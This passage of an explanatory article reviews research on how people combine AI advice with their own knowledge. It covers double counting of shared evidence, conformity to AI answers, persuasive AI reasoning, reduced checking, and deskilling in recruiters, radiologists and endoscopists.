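If the AI uses ten cues and the doctor knows six of them, the overlap is 0.6. In the X-ray example, the overlap is 1 because the doctor knows the AI's only cue.

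The task in the model is to estimate a number, and the person treats the AI's estimate as independent of their own. The expected squared error is then

1/T + 2 × overlap × a / T²

where a is the precision of the AI's evidence and T is the total of three precisions: the person's starting knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence. The first term is the error the person would have if the evidence really were independent. The second is the cost of the overlap, and it disappears when the overlap is zero.

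The table below uses this formula with an overlap of 0.67 and a precision of 1 for both the person's starting knowledge and their evidence.

| Precision of the AI | Error, person alone | Error, person with AI | Error, AI alone | Value of new information | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.769 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.463 | 0.435 | 0.073 | 0.036 |

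The weak AI in the first row makes the person do worse, because counting the shared evidence twice does more than twice as much harm as the AI's new information does good. In the second row, the AI is as good as the person, and the two do better together than either does alone. In the third row, the person still does better with the AI, but the AI alone would do better than the two together.

That sequence of harm, help and replacement is one of three patterns in the model as the AI improves. With these precisions, it occurs when the overlap is between 0.5 and 0.75. When the overlap is below 0.5, most of what the AI knows is new to the person, so even a weak AI helps, until it improves enough to do better alone. When the overlap is above 0.75, the team never beats both of its members, so the person should work alone until the AI becomes more precise than the person, and then the AI should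 take over.

The last pattern is the most fragile. The upper limit of 0.75 rises towards 1 as the person's starting knowledge shrinks. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same six researchers, applies the idea to yes-or-no decisions that start from even odds, where the pattern holds only when the overlap is complete. The follow-up also allows for people giving the AI less than full weight.

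Someone who ignores the overlap completely can then lose accuracy from a weak AI only if

overlap > 1 − weight / 2

When people give the AI full weight, harm begins at an overlap of 0.5. At a weight of 0.26, it begins only at 0.87. Distrust therefore gives some protection against double counting, and a manager who persuaded staff to trust the AI fully could make them less accurate. But when the overlap is complete and the AI has less information than the person, any weight above zero does harm on average. The doctor who gave the AI half weight is an example. Distrust also means that the team gains less from a strong AI, and that the AI alone overtakes the team sooner.

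### Does the overlap stay the same as AI improves?

The three patterns depend on the assumption that engineers can improve an AI without changing how much it overlaps with the person. Amin and colleagues defend this assumption with a sampling argument. Suppose an AI could learn 1,000 cues, and a doctor knows 300 of them. An AI that learns 100 at random will share about 30 with the doctor, and one that learns 500 will share about 150. In both cases the overlap, the fraction of the AI's cues that the doctor also knows, is about 0.3. On this view, the overlap depends on the field of work and hardly at all on the AI.

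They acknowledge that the overlap can change if the AI gets new kinds of data or if people start attending to different things. The assumption of random sampling is also doubtful, because an AI trained largely on what people have written may learn the widely known cues first. Its overlap with an expert would then start high and fall.

Kong and colleagues tested the assumption with ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from one of two language models. They estimated the overlap from how the workers' and the models' answers varied together across questions. The overlap was 0.127 for Llama-3.1-8b and 0.071 for the stronger GPT-4o, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It varied much more by subject than by model, from about 0.20 in mathematics to 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

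The subject therefore matters, as the theory predicts, but so does the AI. In this comparison, the stronger model had less in common with the workers and could provide more information they lacked. However, two 2024 models from different companies are weak evidence about what happens as one AI improves.

All of these overlaps are far below 0.5, so double counting could not have made a weak AI harmful in ChatBench even if the workers had given it full weight. The data were inconsistent with workers ignoring the overlap completely, but were not enough to determine how much of it they noticed. The workers gave the AI only about 0.285 of the ideal weight, and their accuracy still rose from 61% to 82%. Crowdworkers answering general questions probably share much less evidence with a language model than radiologists share with a program that reads the same image, so correlation neglect likely matters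 more in some jobs than in others.

Amin and colleagues also conclude that an improving AI must eventually do better alone, as long as people keep double counting. That is true only if the AI can keep finding new cues, and their own set-up allows for cues it can't learn, such as what a doctor observes at the bedside. Suppose a doctor has 60 equally useful cues and the AI can only ever learn 40, 20 of which the doctor also has. Even after learning all 40, the AI would know less than the doctor, so letting it decide alone would never be best. Whether the AI eventually does better alone depends on how much of the person's private knowledge it can never learn.

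Giving the AI that knowledge changes the effect of double counting as well. In the first example, if someone entered the patient's history into the system, the AI would report odds of 0.75, the same as the doctor's. A doctor who took this as independent confirmation would reach 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. They would be too sure that the patient was healthy, but the diagnosis would not change.

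## Why do people drop a correct judgement after seeing the AI's answer?

Double counting is a mistake in combining evidence that people can make without feeling inclined to agree with the AI. But people also give up correct judgements because the AI's argument persuades them, or they conform because contradicting it makes them uncomfortable. Unlike persuasion, conformity can change a person's decision without changing their belief. For example, a worker who sees a dog in a photograph may click "cat" because the software chose it.

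Here, "conformity" means normative conformity, in which people go along with others to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. Psychologists often use the word more broadly to include informational conformity, in which people assume that others are more likely to be right. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs at once, distinguishes the two.

### A hiring experiment

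Chen and colleagues tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people use their private knowledge or gets in the way. They recruited 752 people online to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. Personality fit stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. A formula determined whom the company should hire. It added 1 to a candidate's score for each point of education, 1.2 for each point of experience and 1.5 for each point of personality fit, and a higher score meant a higher chance of being hired.

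For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI (Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro) had only education and experience to go on. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, which the AI was not given. Everyone had the same ten past hiring decisions to learn from, and nobody found out between rounds whether they had been right.

Participants first made their own decision on each candidate, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision, including their initial ones. One group saw the recommendation after a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". Another read a single line of reasoning first, and a third read three lines of reasoning that all led to the same answer.

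| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions agreeing with the AI, without private knowledge | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions agreeing with the AI, with private knowledge | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in final accuracy from private knowledge, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

In every group, participants followed the AI less and became much more accurate once they knew something it didn't. But those who read the AI's reasoning followed it more than those who didn't, and gained less from their private knowledge. The length of the reasoning did not detectably affect how often people agreed with the AI, although older research on persuasion generally finds that longer arguments persuade more.

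The agreement figures include decisions where the participant already agreed with the AI, so they don't measure how many people changed their minds. Every group saw the AI's answer, so comparing the groups measures only the effect of adding reasoning to it, not how much private knowledge the answer alone displaced.

### How an argument can outweigh a known fact

The design included two safeguards. Participants decided before seeing the AI's answer, so they couldn't use it to avoid thinking about the candidate or let it shape their first impression. Before the second set of candidates, the experimenters also told participants that the AI had no information on personality fit. This kind of feature transparency had helped in the demand experiments.

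An example from the paper's appendix helps explain why neither safeguard was enough. A candidate is rated 1 for education and 3 for experience. The AI recommends rejecting the candidate, reasoning that the company once rejected someone with the same experience and a much better education, rated 4.

That comparison depends on the two applicants being alike in personality fit, even though it sounds decisive. The earlier applicant's education was worth 3 more points in the formula, but a personality fit rating two steps higher is also worth 3 points. If the earlier applicant had a 2 for personality fit, a current applicant with a 4 is equally strong, and one with a 5 makes the comparison favour hiring.

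A participant decides to hire this candidate, then reads the AI's specific, accurate argument for rejection. Having decided first doesn't help the participant rebut that argument. Knowing that the AI lacks the personality fit rating helps only if the participant works out that the missing rating undermines this comparison.

The AI's reasoning also contains no new evidence, since participants had the same ratings and the same ten past decisions. Someone who treats it as a further reason to reject is counting education and experience twice. But if people added up the AI's arguments, the three in the extensive reasoning should have moved them further than the one in the brief reasoning. The results were similar, which suggests that people respond more to having a plausible argument than to how many there are.

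In the experiment, displayed reasoning still had an effect even though every participant had both safeguards. This doesn't show that the safeguards were useless, since the effect might have been larger without them.

The explanations participants read may also have left out signs of the AI's doubt. Chen and colleagues expected an AI's reasoning to contain such signs, which could help people judge it. But the raw reasoning was too long to use, so they had a language model rewrite it. They asked for three reasons supporting the final decision in the extensive version, and told the model not to give a verdict such as "difficult to decide" in the brief version.

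The data gave plenty of grounds for doubt. In the paper's sample prompt, the company hired one of two past applicants with identical ratings for education and experience and rejected the other. It also hired another applicant but rejected two people with the same education and more experience. Reasoning that focused on these inconsistencies might have reminded participants that something else was affecting the outcomes. The experiment is therefore good evidence about confident summaries of reasoning, but weaker evidence about reasoning that includes the doubts.

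Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, for the possibility that visible reasoning makes people less likely to accept wrong answers. That paper covers explanations, sources and inconsistencies. An experiment that removes the inconsistencies can't rule out that they would have helped people reject wrong answers.

### How much of the smaller gain is crowding out?

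A gain in accuracy can shrink because people started out more accurate, so a smaller gain doesn't by itself show that reasoning crowds out private knowledge. Chen and colleagues draw that conclusion because the gain fell from 18.2 points to 16.2 and 15.0. For example, participants with no reasoning might have gone from 61.8% correct to 80%, and those with extensive reasoning from 65% to 80%. The gains would then be 18.2 and 15 points, but both groups would finish equally accurate and the reasoning would have done no harm.

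Some of this probably happened. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people had no private knowledge, because the AI was the better judge and people followed it more.

The agreement figures limit how much of the difference this can explain. Participants had only two possible decisions on each candidate, so changing one decision in a hundred changes accuracy by at most one percentage point. Extensive reasoning raised agreement in the first phase by 2 points. If it worked only by getting people to agree when they otherwise wouldn't have, it raised their accuracy in that phase by at most 2 points. Their gain was 3.2 points smaller than that of participants who saw no reasoning, so in that case they must have finished at least 1.2 points less accurate.

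| | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in the gain from private knowledge | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Most that a better start can explain | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Loss in final accuracy | 0.7 to 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.2 |

(The upper limits assume that reasoning did not reduce accuracy in the first phase.)

A loss in that range is consistent with the study's design. Chen and colleagues set up the formula so that people who knew personality fit would be more accurate than the AI. When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so the more accurate party is right in most disagreements. Deferring to the AI more often should therefore lower accuracy, unless people defer mainly when they are wrong. Extensive reasoning added 4.4 agreements with the AI per hundred decisions in the second phase. Accuracy would fall by 1.2 points if people followed the AI to a wrong answer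 in about 2.8 of those decisions and to a right answer in the other 1.6.

But the calculation fails if the reasoning also made people better at choosing when to agree with the AI. The AI's reasoning compared candidates with past applicants, and reading it 20 times could have taught participants to make the same comparisons. Their accuracy in the first phase could then have risen by more than their agreement did, and the final loss could be smaller than 1.2 points or zero. The result for brief reasoning is less certain, because a loss of 0.7 points would be hard to distinguish from chance with groups of 250.

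Extensive reasoning probably crowded out some private knowledge, though less than the headline comparison implies. Even the largest loss in the table is under a fifth of the 18.2 points that personality fit was worth. The task was also artificial, since participants received personality fit as a number on a screen and only about 60% of them had any hiring experience. Chen and colleagues think experts could be harder to sway because they are more confident, or easier to sway if the AI uses the authoritative language of their field.

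### When agreement helps and when it hurts

In the hiring experiment, the AI's reasoning made people agree with it both when it knew as much as they did and when it knew less. Research on explanations found the same pattern before chatbots were common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked at eight earlier studies in which people did better with an AI that explained its answers, and in all eight the AI alone would have done better still. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it will raise their score, even if it doesn't help them tell when the AI is wrong.

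Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 participants judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The explanations for the reviews highlighted the words that mattered most to the prediction, while those for the logic questions were short written arguments.

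Teams of a person and an AI did better than either alone. But explaining the AI's answers did not significantly improve team performance compared with just showing how confident the AI was. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. In a pilot study, highlighting the words that supported each possible answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers, perhaps because it reminded them that there was a case for the other answer.

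Language models produce more fluent explanations, but these still lead people to accept wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not check the AI's answers. Both the model's reasoning and explanations written afterwards made them more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers often overlooked flawed steps in a model's reasoning, and their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with its conclusion.

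Explanations may also make the AI's errors harder to catch than a plain statement of its confidence does, but this is less certain. Cohen, Kraus and colleagues found in 2026 that people recovered from the AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time when they saw an explanation and 37.5% of the time when they saw the AI's confidence as a number. The researchers first presented this as a "persuasion paradox", as SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts. In August they retitled the paper and reported that the differences between their four conditions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

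### Explanations among professional evaluators

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test in a real organisation. In the study, 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a competition for social innovations. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with a written rationale.

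Compared with recommendations alone, the rationales made evaluators follow the AI more across 3,002 decisions, especially when it recommended rejecting an entry, but did not improve their decisions. A newer version of the paper, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), makes a stronger claim. Recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not, because the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly rejects the AI's advice. Evaluators who read rationales rejected more entries that an independent expert panel wanted to keep.

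An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), suggests that AI recommendations are most likely to displace private knowledge when the criteria are subjective. On those criteria, evaluators followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with a rationale. On objective criteria, evaluators who engaged more closely with the material overrode the AI more often. An evaluator's experience can matter most on subjective criteria, but there is no fact to check the AI's rationale against. However, the experiment did not give evaluators any private facts, so it can't show that the rationales displaced them. It also treats the experts' verdict as correct, though experts can misjudge unconventional ideas too.

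### When an explanation helps

Explanations don't always harm judgement. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes how people are more willing to check an explanation when checking is easier than doing the task. If checking the explanation for a summary takes as much effort as reading the original passage, people tend to accept the summary.

Knowing a relevant fact that the AI lacks could make its explanation easy to check. For example, a doctor who reads that an AI's diagnosis rests on a patient's normal weight, but knows the patient has just lost ten kilograms, can immediately see what is wrong. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports some support for this from an experiment in which people made decisions with an AI's predictions. Explanations that complemented people's private information made their decisions more accurate, but people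 undervalued those explanations when choosing whether to see them.

This result and the hiring experiment may be compatible. An explanation is useful to someone with private knowledge if it shows what the AI has or hasn't taken into account. The hiring participants already knew that, so the AI's reasoning gave them little besides arguments for its answer.

Explanations can also lead people to override the AI more often without making them more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research in which an AI used short biographies to predict whether someone was a teacher or a professor. When its explanations highlighted words such as "he" and "she", participants suspected gender bias and overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than when the highlighted words concerned the job, but those overrides were no more accurate. The participants had a reason to distrust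 the AI in general but no fact about the person they were judging.

### Following an answer that is plainly wrong

Conformity is easiest to study when the right answer is obvious, because people then have little reason to think that anyone else knows better. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the best-known example, Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment. Each real participant sat in a row with seven actors and answered questions whose right answers were plain to see. In 12 of the 18 rounds, all the actors gave the same wrong answer. Some participants went along with them, and even those who never did often felt a need to justify themselves without being asked.

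Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, adapted this method to AI. In four studies, 1,445 online workers classified simple images that people could classify perfectly without help, and the AI sometimes recommended a clearly wrong answer. According to AIMLAB, Zalmanson's research group at Tel Aviv University, between 19% and 26.5% of participants followed the wrong recommendations.

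Most participants therefore kept to what they saw. The share of participants who gave way can also be much higher than the share of answers that were wrong. If a quarter of workers each gave way once in ten tasks, only 2.5% of all answers would be wrong. A 2023 conference version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, reports the rate per task. Across three studies with 1,085 workers, they followed the wrong advice on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks.

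Liel and Zalmanson argue that much of this comes from normative pressure. Workers who felt more uncomfortable about disagreeing with the AI were more likely to follow it, and this discomfort statistically accounted for part of the effect. Workers may also have doubted their own eyes or accepted the recommendation to save effort. Because the experimenters measured discomfort but did not manipulate it, they can't rule out that something else, such as a lack of confidence, made people both uneasy and compliant.

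Earlier research only partly supports the idea that people feel social pressure from software. In the studies that *More Isn't Always Better* reviews, people making simple visual judgements conformed less to robots and virtual characters than to other people. But in 2023, Liel and Zalmanson found that workers followed an algorithm's advice more often than identical advice from humans. They attribute the pressure to the legitimacy that algorithms have in workplaces. That could explain the difference, since an online worker may see the AI's answer as the one the employer expects, whereas a robot in a laboratory game has no such authority.

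The worker and the AI saw the same pictures in these studies, so the worker had no private knowledge. The studies show that some people will give up even a judgement they can confirm by looking. It is an open question whether a private fact is easier to defend. A doctor who disagrees with an AI can point to something found in an examination, which gives the disagreement a respectable reason. But if nobody else can verify the fact, defending it may feel riskier than going along with the AI.

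People may also conform to an AI because its reasoning gives it authority. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants made moral choices and then saw answers that contradicted theirs. An AI's answers had little influence when it gave no reasons, and some participants dismissed them as the work of a "soulless machine". When the AI gave reasons, people conformed about as often as they did to a human majority, and they described the AI as rational and unbiased.

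### When more is at stake

Workers in the image studies conformed less when they believed their decisions had a large effect on real life. They may have been conforming to avoid discomfort, and serious consequences gave them a reason to tolerate that discomfort. They may also have been careless until the consequences made them pay attention.

Paying people for correct answers has a similar effect when they solve problems with a faulty AI. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which participants rejected 20% of the AI's wrong answers to logic puzzles. When the experimenters paid for each correct answer and gave feedback, participants rejected 42% but still accepted more than half.

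*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the same partial improvement in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and let participants decline to answer. With the AI available, participants almost never declined, and they were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones made participants follow the AI less and admit ignorance more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI.

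Someone who follows an AI only to avoid disagreeing should remain doubtful, so people who become more confident in the wrong answer have probably been persuaded rather than just conforming. The AI's reasoning also influenced the hiring participants, even though they had money at stake on every decision. Incentives can make people examine an argument more closely, but they don't give people the fact or skill they need to see what is wrong with it.

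### Persuaded or just going along?

Observers often can't tell which pressure was behind a decision, even from the person's own account of it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, there were two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The specialists didn't know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they had already taken a side, an agent that favoured the other option made them 53 percentage points more likely to switch.

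The coin flip shows that the specialists' own judgement had little influence on which option they chose. Their choices were not errors, since neither option was wrong, and a good argument is a legitimate reason to change one's mind. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. The arguments may have convinced them, or they may have used the arguments to defend a choice they had made to avoid disagreeing.

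## Do people gather less information when an AI advises them?

Double counting, persuasion and conformity all affect knowledge that a person already has. An AI's recommendation can also keep people from acquiring knowledge. For example, a doctor might normally find out about a patient's recent trip abroad by asking a few extra questions. If the software has already offered a diagnosis, the doctor may not ask them, and so may never learn about the trip.

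Not asking questions may be reasonable, because asking takes time and the answers change fewer decisions when the AI is right more often.

### When checking stops being worthwhile

Suppose a recruiter earns $10 for each correct decision, and the employer gains $50 from it. The recruiter can accept the AI's answer or check the application thoroughly. A check takes $1.50 worth of the recruiter's time and leads to the right decision in 95% of cases.

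| AI's accuracy | Gain from a check, to the recruiter | Gain from a check, to the employer | Does the recruiter check? | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $2.00 | $10.00 | Yes | 95% |
| 85% | $1.00 | $5.00 | No | 85% |
| 94% | $0.10 | $0.50 | No | 94% |

With the 85% AI, checking is no longer worthwhile for the recruiter, so the recruiter stops and the team does worse than it did with the 75% AI. The check would still have been worthwhile for the employer. With the 94% AI, skipping it makes sense for both of them.

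The drop is large because this recruiter treats every application alike. An AI that shows how sure it is lets people check only the doubtful ones. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this situation. The AI gives each candidate a score, and the person can pay a fixed cost C, as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth, to learn the right answer for certain. The person checks only if

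C < chance that the candidate is good < 1 − C

A more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. The team makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because the person checks everyone, or with a perfect AI, because no checking is needed. It does make some when the AI's accuracy is between those extremes.

In this model, though, the damage is small. If half the candidates are good and C is 0.1, replacing a 75% AI with an 85% one raises the team's error rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. At a C of 0.2 the error rates are almost equal, and at 0.3 the better AI reduces errors from 9.0% to 7.1%. The better AI never raises the error rate by more than about 0.6 percentage points, whatever the value of C.

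In Dell'Acqua's model, the decision-maker must check completely or not at all. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) lets people gather as much information as they like, with the effort depending on how much uncertainty the information removes. In this model, AI advice never makes decisions worse on average if there are only two possibilities, such as a good candidate and a bad one. Suppose someone normally keeps looking until they are 90% sure either way. If the AI's advice makes them 80% sure, they still continue to 90%, but with less work. If it makes them 95% sure, they end up surer than they would have been alone.

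When there are three possibilities, advice can make decisions worse. In one example, a treatment is worth 3 to severely ill patients (10% of the total), 1 to mildly ill patients (30%), and -3 to the other 60%, whom it harms. Without an AI, the doctor runs tests, and the decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient. If an AI identifies every severe case, the doctor treats those patients and stops testing the rest, since most of them should not have the treatment anyway. The average falls to 0.300 because the mildly ill go untreated. The doctor is still better off, having saved 0.244 per patient in testing costs. Whether this counts as a failure depends on who pays for the tests and who needs the treatment.

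### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelance platform at an average of $40.25 an hour. Each recruiter screened 44 applicants for a software job, judging only whether each applicant's maths ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of each application and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

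Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the true answer. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. Recruiters practised on 12 applicants with feedback, and the results below cover the remaining 32 applicants. They exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
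|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

(These are the averages for recruiters without AI, plus the estimated effect of each AI.)

The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and says that recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% one. But the difference in correct decisions is one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The evidence for a difference comes from the score that also counts recruiters' confidence, and it is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Recruiters can raise that score by being more confident in their correct answers, without answering more questions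 correctly.

Experienced recruiters account for most of the pattern. Their accuracy was 3.1 points higher with the 75% AI than that of similar recruiters who had no AI, but only 1.0 point higher with the 85% AI. For less experienced recruiters, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. Dell'Acqua argues that experienced recruiters rely more on their own judgement, which helps with a poor AI and hurts with a very good one. But these figures have wide margins of error, so the two groups may not really differ.

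### Were the recruiters asleep?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, compares the recruiters with the AI working alone. Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI were right about as often as the AI itself. Those with the 85%-accurate AI were right only 74.4% of the time, so their interventions lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Collins concludes that they didn't defer to the AI enough, and that the employer should remove them from simple prediction tasks like this one.

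Recruiters' acceptance rates support this. They accepted about 74% of the 85% AI's recommendations and overrode about 26 in every hundred. To end up with 74.4% correct, they must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one in roughly 18 of those overrides and corrected a mistake in only 8. These counts are rough, because the same arithmetic implies that recruiters with the 75% AI caught nearly all its mistakes, which is hard to believe. Even recruiters whose AI was always right overrode it about 15% of the time.

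Recruiters with the better AI made slightly but not significantly better decisions than those with no AI. Collins also quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which wrongly says they made worse decisions.

Collins also objects to the instructions. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words could have caused the difference, and Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The wording is a smaller problem for the theory than for the practical advice, since the theory requires only that people work harder when they believe the AI is worse. But if the wording is responsible, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously.

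The result for time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference far too large to be chance. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the experiment shows that a weaker AI made people work longer than usual, not that a good AI made them careless. The extra time didn't clearly go into gathering information, since the number of clicks barely changed.

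Recruiters also had little private knowledge to gather. The applications and the algorithms drew on the same survey, so a recruiter who looked harder was mostly studying the same kind of data the AI had learned from. If recruiters could phone a former employer, their extra effort might be more useful, and removing them might do more harm.

### What people look at

Eye-tracking measures information gathering more directly. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read mammograms with and without an AI. Their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast with the AI and 11.1% without it, according to figures on cancer.fr, but with the AI they looked at the suspicious area for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. They took about as long overall and detected cancer more accurately with the AI, even though they looked at less of the image.

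Gathering less information does more harm than good when the AI misses something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening service, half of whom had at least 14 years' experience, to see how they responded to wrong suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers the readers found fell by 32 percentage points and they looked at the images less. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

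### Does the loss outlast the task?

Time, clicks and gaze measure effort on the current case. They don't measure whether people become less skilled, which researchers can test only by taking the AI away.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and some of the participants could use a chatbot that already had the answers. The experimenters then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems.

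| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overstates the loss because of how Liu and colleagues screened participants. They excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the chatbot. The second experiment screened people with a test they took before anyone had the chatbot, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

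Some of the remaining gap may come from motivation. Participants who had used the AI skipped more problems, though the difference was not significant in the second experiment. If they would have solved all of those problems, skipping would explain about half the gap in each experiment. Nobody earned more for a correct answer, and losing a helpful tool halfway through could make people less willing to try.

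The comparison group had spent the session practising, so they may have learned more without the AI users losing any skill. In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

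Liu and colleagues tested people only minutes later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a school trial by Bastani and colleagues, with about 1,000 pupils, that also measured the effect in an exam. Pupils who practised maths with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those without access, but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without it. A version that worked more like a tutor reduced the harm.

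### Clinicians who already have the skill

Studies of experienced clinicians better test whether people lose skills they have already learned. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

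A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the starting rate in either group.

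Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the AI on other patients, and that the effect fades once the AI is gone. That would make the decline more like a lapse in attention than a lost skill. The Norwegian experts also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six trainees, found that learning with the software improved their later examinations. On present evidence, AI help can reduce what learners gain from practice, but whether experts lose lasting skill is uncertain.

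### What happens to private knowledge?

None of these studies measured private knowledge, which doesn't necessarily rise or fall with skill. A doctor who has become worse at spotting polyps can still know that the patient's father had bowel cancer, and a recruiter who is as skilled as ever has no private knowledge about an applicant without making the telephone call.

The link between effort and private knowledge is so far mostly theoretical. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people whose effort teaches them about their own circumstances and also adds a little to what everyone knows. In the model, AI advice improves decisions now but weakens the incentive to make that effort. If people respond strongly enough to the incentive and the AI is accurate enough, the shared knowledge eventually disappears.

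But a better AI doesn't always make private facts less worth looking for. In the earlier example of 100 cases, finding them added nine correct decisions both before and after the AI improved on the ordinary cases. If someone has to look into every case to find those facts and sees the AI's errors fall from 20 to 12, they might reasonably assume that looking has become less useful and stop, even though most of the remaining errors are now ones that only they could catch.

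## Why do people hand the wrong cases to the AI?

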